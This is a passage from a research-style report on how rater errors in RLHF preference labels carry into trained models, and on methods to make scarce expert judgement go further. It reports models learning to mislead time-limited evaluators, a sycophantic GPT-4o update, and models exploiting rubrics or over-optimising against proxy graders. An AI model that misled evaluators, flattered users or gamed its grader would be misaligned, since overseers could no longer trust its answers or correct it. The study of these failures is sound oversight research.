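If the non-experts do slightly worse and pick the sound answer 35% of the time, its share of the labels falls to 46%. The learned difference becomes $\ln(0.46/0.54)$, or −0.16, so training favours the unsound answer. The developer could fix this by raising the expert share to half, which would give the sound answer 62.5% of the labels and a learned difference of +0.51. The learned difference would be zero at an expert share of about 27%.

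When raters favour the sound answer only 46% of the time, more labels make the result worse. With 100 labels, there is about an 18% chance that most of them favour the sound answer. With 1,000 labels the chance is about 0.5%, and with 10,000 it is practically zero.

These results depend on non-experts doing worse than a coin flip. That is unlikely over a whole dataset, because in most comparisons the worse answer isn't the more appealing one, and a rater who knows nothing about a subject would get about half right by guessing. But it is quite possible that non-experts do worse than chance on one kind of comparison, such as the choice between a vivid forecast of 95% and a careful one of 40%. A model could then learn good habits from most of its training and a bad one for cases where sound reasoning is less appealing than the alternative.

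A simulation in *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) shows how closely models can learn their raters' mistakes. The researchers trained three sizes of the model Flan-T5 on two-option questions about everyday physical tasks. One simulated rater answered correctly 90% of the time and the other two only 10%, so just 37% of the labels were right. On new questions, the smallest model scored 51%, the middle one 46% and the largest 26%. The largest scored 78% when trained on correct answers. Real raters are hardly ever wrong 90% of the time, and on the datasets with more than two options the larger models did better than the small ones. Still, a more capable model doesn't automatically correct for bad labels, and may just be better at learning them.

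Checking how well a reward model predicts raters' choices won't reveal errors it learned from those raters, even if the choices were held out of training, because the held-out choices come from the same raters. If 54% of labels favour the unsound answer, a reward model that also favours it will predict the labels better than one that favours the sound answer. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that people and AI judges often failed to notice when an experimenter had swapped their choices, and that standard reward-model measures couldn't identify the resulting corruption.

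### Majority votes

Asking several raters to judge each comparison and keeping the majority verdict is a common way to improve labels. It makes good raters better and bad raters worse. If three people are each right with probability $p$ and make unrelated mistakes, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are.

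| Number of raters | Majority's accuracy if each rater is right 70% of the time | Majority's accuracy if each rater is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |

In the 20-minute budget, using three raters instead of one added $7.4 million in wages. When raters are right 40% of the time, the extra raters make the labels worse.

Voting may be a poor use of money even when raters make only random mistakes. A majority vote among three raters on one comparison cuts a 30% error rate to 22%, and the resulting label is worth about 0.32 of a perfect one. If each rater judged a different comparison instead, their three labels would together be worth 0.48 of a perfect one. Voting makes more sense for a gold item or a test set, where the developer needs the individual verdicts to be right.

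### Why training magnifies the errors

Raters who judge a model's current answers accurately can still be badly wrong about the answers it writes after training. Suppose a model can produce 100 different answers to a question. Five are excellent, five look excellent to raters but have a hidden flaw, and the other 90 are obviously mediocre. The raters misjudge only 5% of these answers.

Training then makes the highest-scoring answers more probable. If it continues until the model writes only those ten, half of its answers will be flawed ones that raters approve of. The raters' error rate will have risen from 5% to 50%, although their judgement hasn't changed. The answers they overrate get the same high scores as the good ones, so training favours both. If a confident tone is easier to learn than a sound argument, the model may learn to write the flawed answers first.

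*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) used questions designed to trigger reasoning errors, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer to the correct one at a fixed rate. The researchers trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train a language model, Mistral 7B, which had answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly before this training.

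When the simulated raters split evenly, the trained model scored 47.9%, close to its score without training. When three out of four preferences favoured the biased answer, it scored 1.8%. So an error in most of the preferences can become one the model makes almost every time.

Developers can limit this with a penalty for drifting, which Ouyang and colleagues used in InstructGPT. The penalty lowers a model's reward when it concentrates on a few high-scoring answers. Developers can also have raters label the model's new answers, but this helps only if the raters can see the flaws in them.

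### Time-limited evaluators and wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people by comparing how well they could judge a model's answers before and after the model went through RLHF. The tasks were two-choice questions about long passages and programming problems. Both have known correct answers, so the researchers could check the evaluators' judgments.

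For the reading questions, the researchers trained two versions of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and the other on people's judgements of arguments for this type of question. For programming, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests of each problem, because people in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests.

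They then hired 35 experienced readers from Upwork and ten students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. Correct verdicts earned higher pay. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions for each type of task, without knowing which model had written each answer.

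| Training | Change in answers approved | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of this type of question | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models got barely more answers right. In one case the evaluators' error rate passed 50%, so their verdicts were less accurate than random guessing. The researchers also checked that the evaluators hadn't stopped trying. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers fooled people far less often.

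Other researchers cited this as strong evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models persuasive instead of correct. A later replication, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), found that the training code cut the passages off so early that 86–88% of examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages at all. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, nor could the reward model reward it for doing so, and training could only make the answers sound more convincing.

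Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using Llama 3.1 and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They found milder truncation in the programming experiment, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

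The original researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They said they hid the passages from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check long sources, and that truncation is common because many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

The second part of this reply is more persuasive than the first. Raters who judge a policy analysis without opening its sources are in much the same position as a reward model that has no access to the passage. But in that case the experiment tests what happens when nobody can check the answer, whereas *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* presented it as standard RLHF. A developer that supplies the relevant sources might get Chandna and colleagues' result instead.

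The human measurements still hold after the critique. The 35 readers had the passages, and they did approve more wrong answers from the trained model. But the critique undermines the claim that normal training would produce such a model. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how well evaluators would have judged the properly trained version's answers. Wen and colleagues also didn't vary the evaluators' ability or test longer time limits, though those comparisons would have been the most useful for deciding whether to pay for better raters.

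### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A real product provides better evidence of this failure, although the raters in that case were users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later (FXStreet, *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT*, 2025).

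Before the release, the model had done well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and a small number of users had seemed to like it in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of people. But OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* admits that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

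The testers hadn't identified the problem precisely. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI had told them to focus on tone and style and had given them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some worried more about the change in tone than about flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its pre-release checks didn't include a test for it.

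Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automatic tests and A/B tests over the testers. But the decision was harder than that suggests. Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check, and points out that strange behaviour is common during development and hard to pin down. A company that stopped a launch whenever a few testers felt uneasy might release very little. It would have been more practical to ask the testers for examples of what felt wrong and show those to other experts.

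The case resembles the pool of raters in which experts are outvoted. Users liked agreeable answers, and asking more users would have produced more approval. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used their feedback. A few people who knew what to expect from the model noticed that something was wrong, but the company gave their impressions less weight than the numbers.

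The update is weaker evidence about paid raters. Users judge answers to their own questions and like to hear that they are right, while a contractor usually has no stake in the answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products, but they doubt that the 2024 experiment is much evidence about training on hired raters' feedback. The update changed how agreeable the model was, but nobody measured whether its arguments got worse.

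### Working out who is reliable

If some raters are much better than others, the developer wants to give the better raters' labels more weight. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to do this without knowing any correct answers. Their method starts with a provisional verdict on each item, such as the majority's, and estimates each rater's accuracy from how often they agree with those verdicts. It then works out new verdicts that give more weight to the more accurate raters, re-estimates everyone's accuracy, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

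With three raters and two equally common verdicts, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Give each rater a score $x = 2p - 1$, where $p$ is how often they are right. A perfect rater scores 1, someone who guesses scores 0, and someone who is wrong more often than right has a negative score. If raters' mistakes are unrelated, the rate $a$ at which two of them agree satisfies

$$2a_{12} - 1 = x_1 x_2$$

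Suppose Ana agrees with Ben on 66% of comparisons and with Carla on 58%, while Ben and Carla agree on 54%. The three products are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying Ana's two products and dividing by the third gives the square of her score:

$$x_{\text{Ana}}^2 = \frac{0.32 \times 0.16}{0.08} = 0.64$$

Ana's score is therefore 0.8, so she is right 90% of the time. Dividing her products with Ben and Carla by 0.8 gives their scores, 0.4 and 0.2, so they are right 70% and 60% of the time. The developer has identified Ana as the best rater without using any gold items. A majority vote among the three would be right 83% of the time. The weighted verdict always matches Ana's, because her vote counts for more than the other two combined, so it is right 90% of the time.

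But 0.64 has two square roots, 0.8 and −0.8. If Ana's score is −0.8, she is right 10% of the time, Ben 30% and Carla 40%, and they would agree with each other exactly as often as if her score were 0.8, so the agreement rates can't distinguish the two cases. The method gets the right answer here only because it assumes that the majority is usually right.

Now suppose Ana is still right 90% of the time, but Ben and Carla tend to fall for confident answers and are right only 40% of the time. Ana agrees with each of them on 42% of comparisons, and they agree with each other on 52%. The calculation again gives Ana a score of 0.8 or −0.8. Either Ana is an expert and the others are worse than chance, or Ana is nearly always wrong and the others are slightly better than chance.

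Starting from the majority verdict, the Dawid–Skene method converges on the second explanation. A rater who is wrong 90% of the time is very informative, so the method reverses Ana's verdicts rather than ignoring them, and the final labels are right 10% of the time. A majority vote would have been right 59% of the time.

Ten gold items would almost certainly settle the question, since Ana would get about nine right if she is the expert and about one if she isn't. Without them, more comparisons only make the agreement rates more precise, and both explanations would still fit those rates. Hiring more people like Ben and Carla would only make the wrong explanation look more convincing. The same failure can happen with raters who are better than chance overall if they share a mistake about one kind of argument, because Dawid–Skene assumes that raters' mistakes are unrelated and so counts their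 agreement as a sign of accuracy.

### Using the language model as another witness

The method in *REALM* estimates raters' reliability while it trains the language model. It assumes that each label comes either from what the model itself would predict or from a random guess:

$$P(\text{label } y) = \beta\, P_{\text{model}}(y) + \frac{1-\beta}{K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels and $\beta$ is the rater's expertise, from 0 to 1. A rater whose labels fit the model's predictions gets a higher $\beta$, and the model learns more from that rater. With two possible labels, setting $\beta = 1 - 2e$ gives the formula for random flips. Because $\beta$ can't be negative, the method can ignore a rater who is usually wrong, but it can't reverse that rater's labels.

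To simulate an outvoted expert, Ghiasvand and colleagues had every question labeled by one rater who was right 90% of the time and two who were each right 10% of the time. The averages below give equal weight to their results on each of five sets of questions.

| How the researchers used the labels | Average accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene verdicts | 24% |
| Majority verdicts | 37% |
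| All labels, treated alike | 39% |
| REALM | 53% |

Dawid–Skene did worst, as the example of Ana suggests it would. REALM did much better with the same labels, probably for two reasons. Most of the questions had three or more options, so the bad raters' wrong answers were scattered and the correct answer stood out. The language model also had some knowledge from its earlier training, which could shift the result towards the expert's answer. That knowledge wouldn't help if the model had learned the same misconception as the crowd.

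The method also worked on labels from real crowdworkers, including judgements of whether comments on Wikipedia were personal attacks. With one label per comment, it reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. But this dataset used only the 150 most accurate and 150 least accurate workers, so its raters differed more in accuracy than a developer's normally would. When all the raters were similarly good, the method made almost no difference.

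Preference comparisons are difficult for REALM because they have only two options. On the two-option questions, with one rater labelling each question, it estimated the good rater's expertise at 0.28, compared with 0.84 to 0.98 on the other four datasets. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested models of at most 780 million parameters on fixed labels, and didn't test REALM on preferences between long answers. A larger model would have more knowledge, so it might be better at identifying the expert, or it might need less help from the raters.

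### Adjusting the Bradley–Terry model

Other researchers have changed the Bradley–Terry model itself so that it expects some raters to be unreliable. The usual change is to multiply the reward difference by a number, which researchers call the rationality parameter:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta\,\Delta)$$

This $\beta$ measures how strongly a difference in quality affects a rater's choice. When $\beta$ is 1, the formula is the ordinary one. When it is 0.3, a rater choosing between two answers whose rewards differ by 1 picks the better one only 57% of the time, instead of 73%. If the developer knows that a group of raters has a $\beta$ of 0.3, it can take a 57% majority among them as a sign of a large difference, rather than conclude that the two answers are nearly equal in quality.

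In principle, $\beta$ can depend on both the rater and the question, so that a lawyer's choice counts for more on legal arguments than on medical ones. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) tried this in *The Expertise Problem*, using a simulation with four artificial raters, each an expert on some movements of a simple virtual robot. Sending each comparison to the best rater instead of a random one raised the final score from 259 to 890 on a walking task and from 396 to 756 on a balancing task.

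The gain is large, but the algorithm in the simulation was given the identity of the best rater. A developer would have to work that out, and the researchers say they found it difficult to infer in their early attempts. Some comparisons also fell outside every rater's expertise, and a developer can't solve that by choosing among its existing raters.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* applies the idea to language. It adjusts the Bradley–Terry model to account for how well a rater's knowledge and judgement equip them to make a choice. In a setting where raters were likely to make mistakes, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods. This approach is promising for raters who judge tone well but the soundness of reasoning badly, as long as the developer can tell which comparisons are too hard for them.

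A positive $\beta$ can't correct the result when most labels are wrong. If 46% of them favour the sound answer, the ordinary model learns a difference of −0.16. A developer who knows the raters are unreliable and sets $\beta$ to 0.3 for all of them will get −0.53, because a small majority for the wrong answer now counts as a strong signal. The developer has to know which labels to distrust. Crowd-BT, a method described in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, can detect and correct raters who systematically give reversed answers. But it has to learn which direction is reversed, and if it relies only on other raters' choices, it can misclassify a lone expert as one of these raters.

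*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* tries to identify the labels to distrust with a language model. For each comparison, the judging model estimates the probability $D$ that the rater's choice reflects a bias, and the researchers calculate

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which a label starts to lose influence, and $k$ controls how sharply it does so. With illustrative values of 0.5 for $\theta$ and 10 for $k$, a label with a $D$ of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with a $D$ of 0.8 gets 0.05. The estimate depends on the answer the rater chose. If a question tempts people to anchor on an irrelevant number and a rater resists, that rater's label keeps its full influence. Discounting every label on a tempting question would throw away the most useful ones.

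This worked well in the simulation. When three out of four preferences favoured the biased answer, the trained model scored 67.6% instead of 1.8%. When five out of six did, it scored 53.5%, better than its 42.4% before training.

But much of the improvement came from the judging model. For the 21 types of bias on which it was more than 85% accurate, the method improved the trained model's accuracy by over 80 percentage points. For the four types on which it was less than 55% accurate, the improvement was at most one point. Overall, the judging model identified the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time, which is higher than the trained model's final accuracy. Perhaps the developer could have ignored the simulated raters and trained on the judging model's verdicts.

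The judging model also needed some correct answers. Its judgments tended to be backwards for some types of bias, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type to find out when to reverse them. That's about 580 examples for the 29 types, far fewer than the 100,000 comparisons. The examples are easy to write for the gambler's fallacy, which has a textbook answer, but for a mistake that only a specialist in coalition politics would notice, someone has to find that specialist first.

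## Making scarce expert judgement go further

A developer that needs 100,000 expert judgements but can afford only 1,000 has to get a model to supply the rest. The methods for doing this differ in how much expert time they use, and a team would sensibly start with the one that uses the least.

### Letting a model apply written principles

AI feedback is the cheapest method. People write a list of principles, a language model uses them to compare answers, and its choices replace those of the raters in training. The best-known version is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022. For forecasts, one principle could be to prefer the answer whose stated confidence fits its evidence.

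A model can be a better rater than the people a developer would otherwise hire. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built a fact-checking model that searches the web, and tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters from Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies, and 80.6% for a majority vote among those raters.

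AI feedback does not remove the need for human raters. Those percentages could be calculated only because more careful human raters had already labelled the sentences. Jain and colleagues expect people to keep writing the rules that AI raters follow and checking whether the AI raters are right.

Good principles also don't supply the knowledge needed to apply them. A model told to reward justified confidence still has to know whether the 40 past coalitions are a fair comparison for the present one. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLTHF* that the cases a judging model finds hard are often the ones that matter most when a developer is training a model for a specialised task.

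Some evidence suggests that unguided AI feedback adds little. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave a reward model extra training comparisons that a group of language models had checked. Its average score on reward-model tests rose by 0.1 points, which could be chance. When people checked the comparisons, the score rose by 2.3 points. The researchers suggest that their judging models may have been too weak. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the gap may have shrunk.

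### Checking a model's verdicts against experts' verdicts

OpenAI has measured how closely a model grader matches experts on difficult professional work. For the benchmark *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks took a professional seven hours on average. People from the relevant occupation then compared deliverables, such as reports and spreadsheets, without knowing whether a model or a person had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers also trained a grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons.

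Each verdict counted as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts was 1 minus the difference between their scores. It averaged 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between the automated grader and experts.

The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because two people flipping coins would agree half the time. The experts' agreement rate is 20.8 points above that and the grader's is 15.7 points above, about three-quarters as much. If we ignore ties and assume that everyone's mistakes are unrelated, the figures are consistent with experts being right 82% of the time and the grader 74%.

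The grader's mistakes are probably correlated, though. It agreed with experts less when it assessed the work of capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite evidence that models often favour their own answers. This weakness would be especially harmful if OpenAI used the grader for training, because the model being trained would be a capable OpenAI model. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks they had published because the grader couldn't assess them reliably, and they don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

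Experts considered style, format and appearance as well as reasoning, so some of the agreement in these figures may come from the grader and the experts noticing the same badly formatted slides. The overall figures don't show whether the grader is nearly as good as an expert at finding a bad argument.

A later version of the benchmark uses only AI judges. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced its single AI judge with a rotating panel of three in June 2026. A panel reduces the influence of one judge's tastes, but not of tastes that all three share. The company also set the scale so that work by human experts scores about 1,000. A higher score means that the AI judges, on balance, prefer a model's work to an expert's.

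Checking a grader against experts takes far fewer expert judgements than having experts do all the grading. If a grader agrees with experts about 70% of the time, around 320 comparisons are enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. If each comparison takes an expert an hour, at $111 an hour, the check would cost about $36,000. The developer would have to repeat it as the model improves.

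AI feedback can remove most of the rating work, but the developer still needs a few experts who can find the AI grader's mistakes.

### Rubrics and the reasons behind old verdicts

A rubric gives the grader more specific guidance than general principles do. For the coalition question, an expert might write a rubric that awards points for a base rate drawn from comparable governments, and further points for explaining why the estimate differs from it. A model then scores every answer against the rubric. If the expert spends three hours writing it and the model uses it on 1,000 answers, each answer takes about 11 seconds of expert time.

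A model in training can exploit the list of criteria by adding a base rate and a counterargument to every answer. An expert could add a criterion that the base rate must be relevant, but then the grader has to judge relevance, which was the hard part of the original problem. Experts may also be unable to write down some of the criteria they use, as Lin and colleagues' experiment suggested.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, try to recover unwritten criteria from ratings that people have already given. For each rated item, they had a reasoning model generate 16 attempts, each with reasoning and a rating, and kept the first whose rating matched the human one. This gave them written reasoning for each old rating without asking the raters anything.

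They then trained a small open model with 8 billion parameters to produce both the reasoning and the rating. The items were stories, student essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot answers. They measured agreement with human ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two raters put all the items in the same order, 0 if there is no relationship between the orders and −1 if the orders are reversed.

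| Training | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| None | 0.197 |
| Human ratings only | 0.191 |
| Human ratings with recovered reasoning | 0.281 |

If there were no ties, a tau of 0.197 would mean that the model and the humans ordered about 60% of pairs the same way, and 0.281 would mean about 64%. That is a modest gain from labels the developer already owns, and it didn't hold for every task. For judgements of how engaging a story was, tau fell from 0.275 to 0.048.

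The method is weaker evidence of raters' actual reasons than it appears. On a five-point scale, a model that guessed at random would match the human rating at least once in 16 attempts 97% of the time, so the filter removes little bad reasoning when the model's attempts are varied. In a preference comparison, which has only two possible verdicts, a random guess would pass on the first attempt half the time. The recovered reasoning may have helped mainly because the small model was built to reason before answering, and training it on ratings alone taught it to stop reasoning. Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the poor result with ratings alone.

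They also used the recovered reasoning to rewrite the instructions and rubrics for models they couldn't retrain. A language model summarised how the successful attempts had reached each rating and picked out typical criticisms for each point on the scale. With the new instructions, the average tau for four leading models rose from 0.316 to 0.361, and the models agreed more with each other.

This method still depends on expert verdicts, but a developer that already has them could try it in a few days. The developer should ask some of the experts whether the new rubric describes what they were looking for. An expert's reasons would be most useful on disputed items, but Zhang and colleagues discarded any item whose raters disagreed widely.

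### Sending only the hard cases to people

If a model can judge the easy comparisons, experts can spend their time on the hard ones. The difficulty is finding out which are hard without having an expert look at all of them.

In *RLTHF*, a language model first labels the better answer in every comparison. The researchers train a reward model on those labels, then use it to score the same answers. If the labelled winner scores much higher, the label fits the general pattern and is probably correct. If the two scores are similar, the comparison may be hard or mislabelled, so it goes to a person. If the labelled loser scores much higher, the researchers reverse the label. They then train a new reward model on the corrected labels and repeat the process.

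Xu and colleagues report that this method matched the accuracy of a fully human-labelled dataset with 6–7% of the human labels. Models trained on the resulting dataset did better than models trained on human labels alone. Out of 100,000 comparisons, people would judge 6,000–7,000, but the time saved would be smaller if those were the slowest to judge. If each took an hour, judging them would take about a fifth of the time needed to judge all 100,000 at 20 minutes each.

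The two datasets contained chats with an assistant and summaries of Reddit posts, which ordinary raters can judge. Arguments are a harder test because the method flags labels that don't fit the pattern in the data, and systematic errors are part of that pattern. If the labelling model usually favours vivid, confident forecasts, the reward model will learn this preference and its predictions will strongly match the wrong labels, so no expert will see them. In the exceptional cases where the labelling model correctly chose the careful forecast, the method may reverse the label.

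Xu and colleagues have people check some of the labels that look safe, but these make up less than 0.1% of the dataset; in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, that would be fewer than 100. If 5% of the apparently safe labels were wrong in this way, people checking that many would find about five errors, and the developer could easily accept a 95% agreement rate as good. It would be better to send experts a larger random sample of the "easy" cases and look for a pattern in the mistakes.

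*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses human verdicts to find the hard cases. People label a trusted set of comparisons, and the researchers test the reward model on it. For each comparison the model gets wrong, they fetch up to eight similar ones from a pool of unchecked data. When the model is right, they fetch fewer as its confidence rises, with up to four at 60% confidence and only one at 90%. Language models then label the new comparisons, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt.

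Here a person's verdict on a comparison also reveals a weakness in the reward model, and then serves as an example for the language models that work on that weakness. Adding these human-labelled examples to the prompts improved the reward model's average test score by 0.9 points.

After eight rounds, the researchers let the system check tens of millions more comparisons without people. This automatic stage brought the largest gains when they retrained the reward model on the growing dataset. In an earlier version of the project, training on another 12 million unchecked comparisons had produced no improvement over the starting model. Automatic checking worked, but only after people had supplied examples to guide it.

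The finished reward models did less well at judging reasoning. On the reasoning questions in JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers, the best model in the main series scored 75.5%, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 89.8% at its highest reasoning setting. A developer training a model to argue well might do better with a grader that reasons before scoring.

Jain and colleagues used the AI rater's confidence to decide which sentences people would judge. They had the AI judge each sentence 50 times and measured its confidence as the share of those judgements that matched its most common verdict. People judged the 280 sentences on which that share was 62% or less. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for these sentences raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

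That gain came from giving people about 15% of the work. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values did best on the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated, but a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone. The method works when the AI is unsure about the things it gets wrong. That was broadly the case in fact-checking, but it might not be for a judgement about coalition politics, where a model could repeat the same popular misconception 50 times out of 50.

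### Training a grader on experts' written feedback

Routing saves expert time by asking for fewer verdicts. Another way to save it is to learn more from each one. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, had an expert explain its judgements in writing and used the explanations to keep improving a weaker grader. Their basic procedure is a loop:

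1. Train the language model against the weaker grader, called a proxy grader because it stands in for the expert.
2. Have the expert score a few answers from time to time, and stop when those scores start to fall, which is a sign of over-optimisation.
3. Ask the expert for written feedback on the model's latest answers, since earlier feedback won't cover its new mistakes.
4. Use the feedback to correct the grader, and continue training.

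In these experiments, a stronger language model stood in for the expert. In one setting, Claude Opus 4.1 judged 1,000-word short stories by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 judged plans by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. Each plan described the best first experiment for a research proposal on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The research plans are the closer test of expert reasoning. In both settings, the proxy grader was based on the same model that was being trained.

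Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 scored answers. This raised the average score, out of 100, by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured the performance gap recovered, which is the share of that improvement achieved by methods that use fewer expert scores. For the research plans, recovering 35% of the gap is an improvement of about six points.

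| Grader used in training | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy grader with no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy grader with rubrics based on expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy grader fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

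For Haiku, rubrics recovered slightly less than the plain proxy grader, which used the expert's original instructions. They helped Qwen a good deal in the first round, but later rewrites added almost nothing. Once a model has learned to score well on one rubric, it is apparently hard to fix the grader by changing its instructions again. Showing the grader a few of the expert's past judgements mostly worked worse than rubrics.

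Writing each of those rubrics took only ten of the expert's judgements. For every update, the researchers also had the expert judge 800 or 960 answers to find which of several candidate rubrics best matched its opinions. Each check for over-optimisation took another 100 judgements. A developer with human experts would need these extra judgements too, and could easily leave them out of a budget.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques as well as its scores, and updated it at fixed intervals without waiting for the scores to fall. For Haiku, the lighter version began with 3,000 expert judgements and added 1,500 at each update.

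The written critiques made a large difference. When the researchers trained Qwen's grader on scores alone, using as much data as the version that recovered the full gap, the model over-optimised within 200 training steps of every update. A grader trained on critiques alone recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as one trained on both. The researchers ran these comparisons only on the story task, so it is unclear whether critiques matter as much for research plans.

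Human experts take longer to write a critique than to give a score, but the critique may be the part worth paying for. If each judgement and critique together took 30 minutes, a tenfold reduction from 100,000 judgements to 10,000 would cut the wage bill from $3.7 million to about $555,000.

The first reason not to put that figure in a budget yet is that the researchers measured the saving against having the expert score every answer in training, which no developer asks people to do. Developers already train reward models on a limited number of human choices. Compared with that practice, the saving could be much smaller, although the poor results from scores alone suggest that critiques add something.

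The second reason is that the experiment used Opus instead of human experts. Opus gave long explanations every time and fairly stable scores, which typically varied by four or five points when it graded the same story again. Human experts tire, write less, and contradict themselves and each other more. Haiku and Opus also come from the same company, so Haiku may imitate Opus's judgements more easily than a political scientist's. And "100%" means that Opus rated the trained model's work as highly as that of a model trained directly on Opus's scores. If Opus overrates a certain kind of research plan, the method will have reproduced that mistake too.

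A developer would also like to know whether a grader is good enough before spending weeks training against it. Ye and Benton derive an approximate test. For one small step of training, the change in the average expert score is about

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{expert}} \times A_{\text{proxy}}]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score for an answer, and $A_{\text{proxy}}$ is how far the proxy's score for that answer is above or below its average for the same prompt. Suppose the expert scores two answers to a prompt 60 and 40. If the proxy scores the first answer 5 points above its average and the second 5 points below, the mean product is (60 × 5 − 40 × 5)/2 = 50, and training should help. If the proxy scores them the other way round, the mean product is −50, and training should do harm.

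In practice, the test often predicted improvement while the expert's scores were already falling, partly because the models could suddenly become incoherent or far too wordy. It was better for choosing between similar graders. Measuring the match between expert and proxy cleanly also took on the order of 1,000 expert judgements, so a developer that can obtain only 1,000 would use them all to find out whether its grader works.

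Fine-tuning needs a lot of data for a different reason. Qwen's grader matched the expert less well after training on a small number of critiques, and improved only with more. The researchers recommend a first batch in the thousands. This counts against buying only 1,000 superb judgements, at least for a grader this small, though a stronger one might learn from fewer.

They also tried choosing which answers the expert should discuss, such as those where the proxy and the expert disagreed most. For writing rubrics and examples, this worked no better than choosing at random. This seems to conflict with the success of routing, but the tasks differ. Correcting a wrong label improves the dataset wherever the error was, while ten unusual cases may be a poor basis for a general rubric.

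### Giving raters an AI assistant

The remaining option is to help people judge better or faster. An AI assistant might find sources, point out flaws or suggest a verdict. In *Scalable Oversight*, a 2024 talk, Bridgers described the plan behind Google DeepMind's experiments. Their fact-checking model was better than ordinary raters but worse than expert fact-checkers, and the team hoped that raters and the model together could match the experts. If this approach also works for judging arguments, a developer would need fewer experts.

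The main danger is that raters will copy the assistant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety research, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer may always defer to it.

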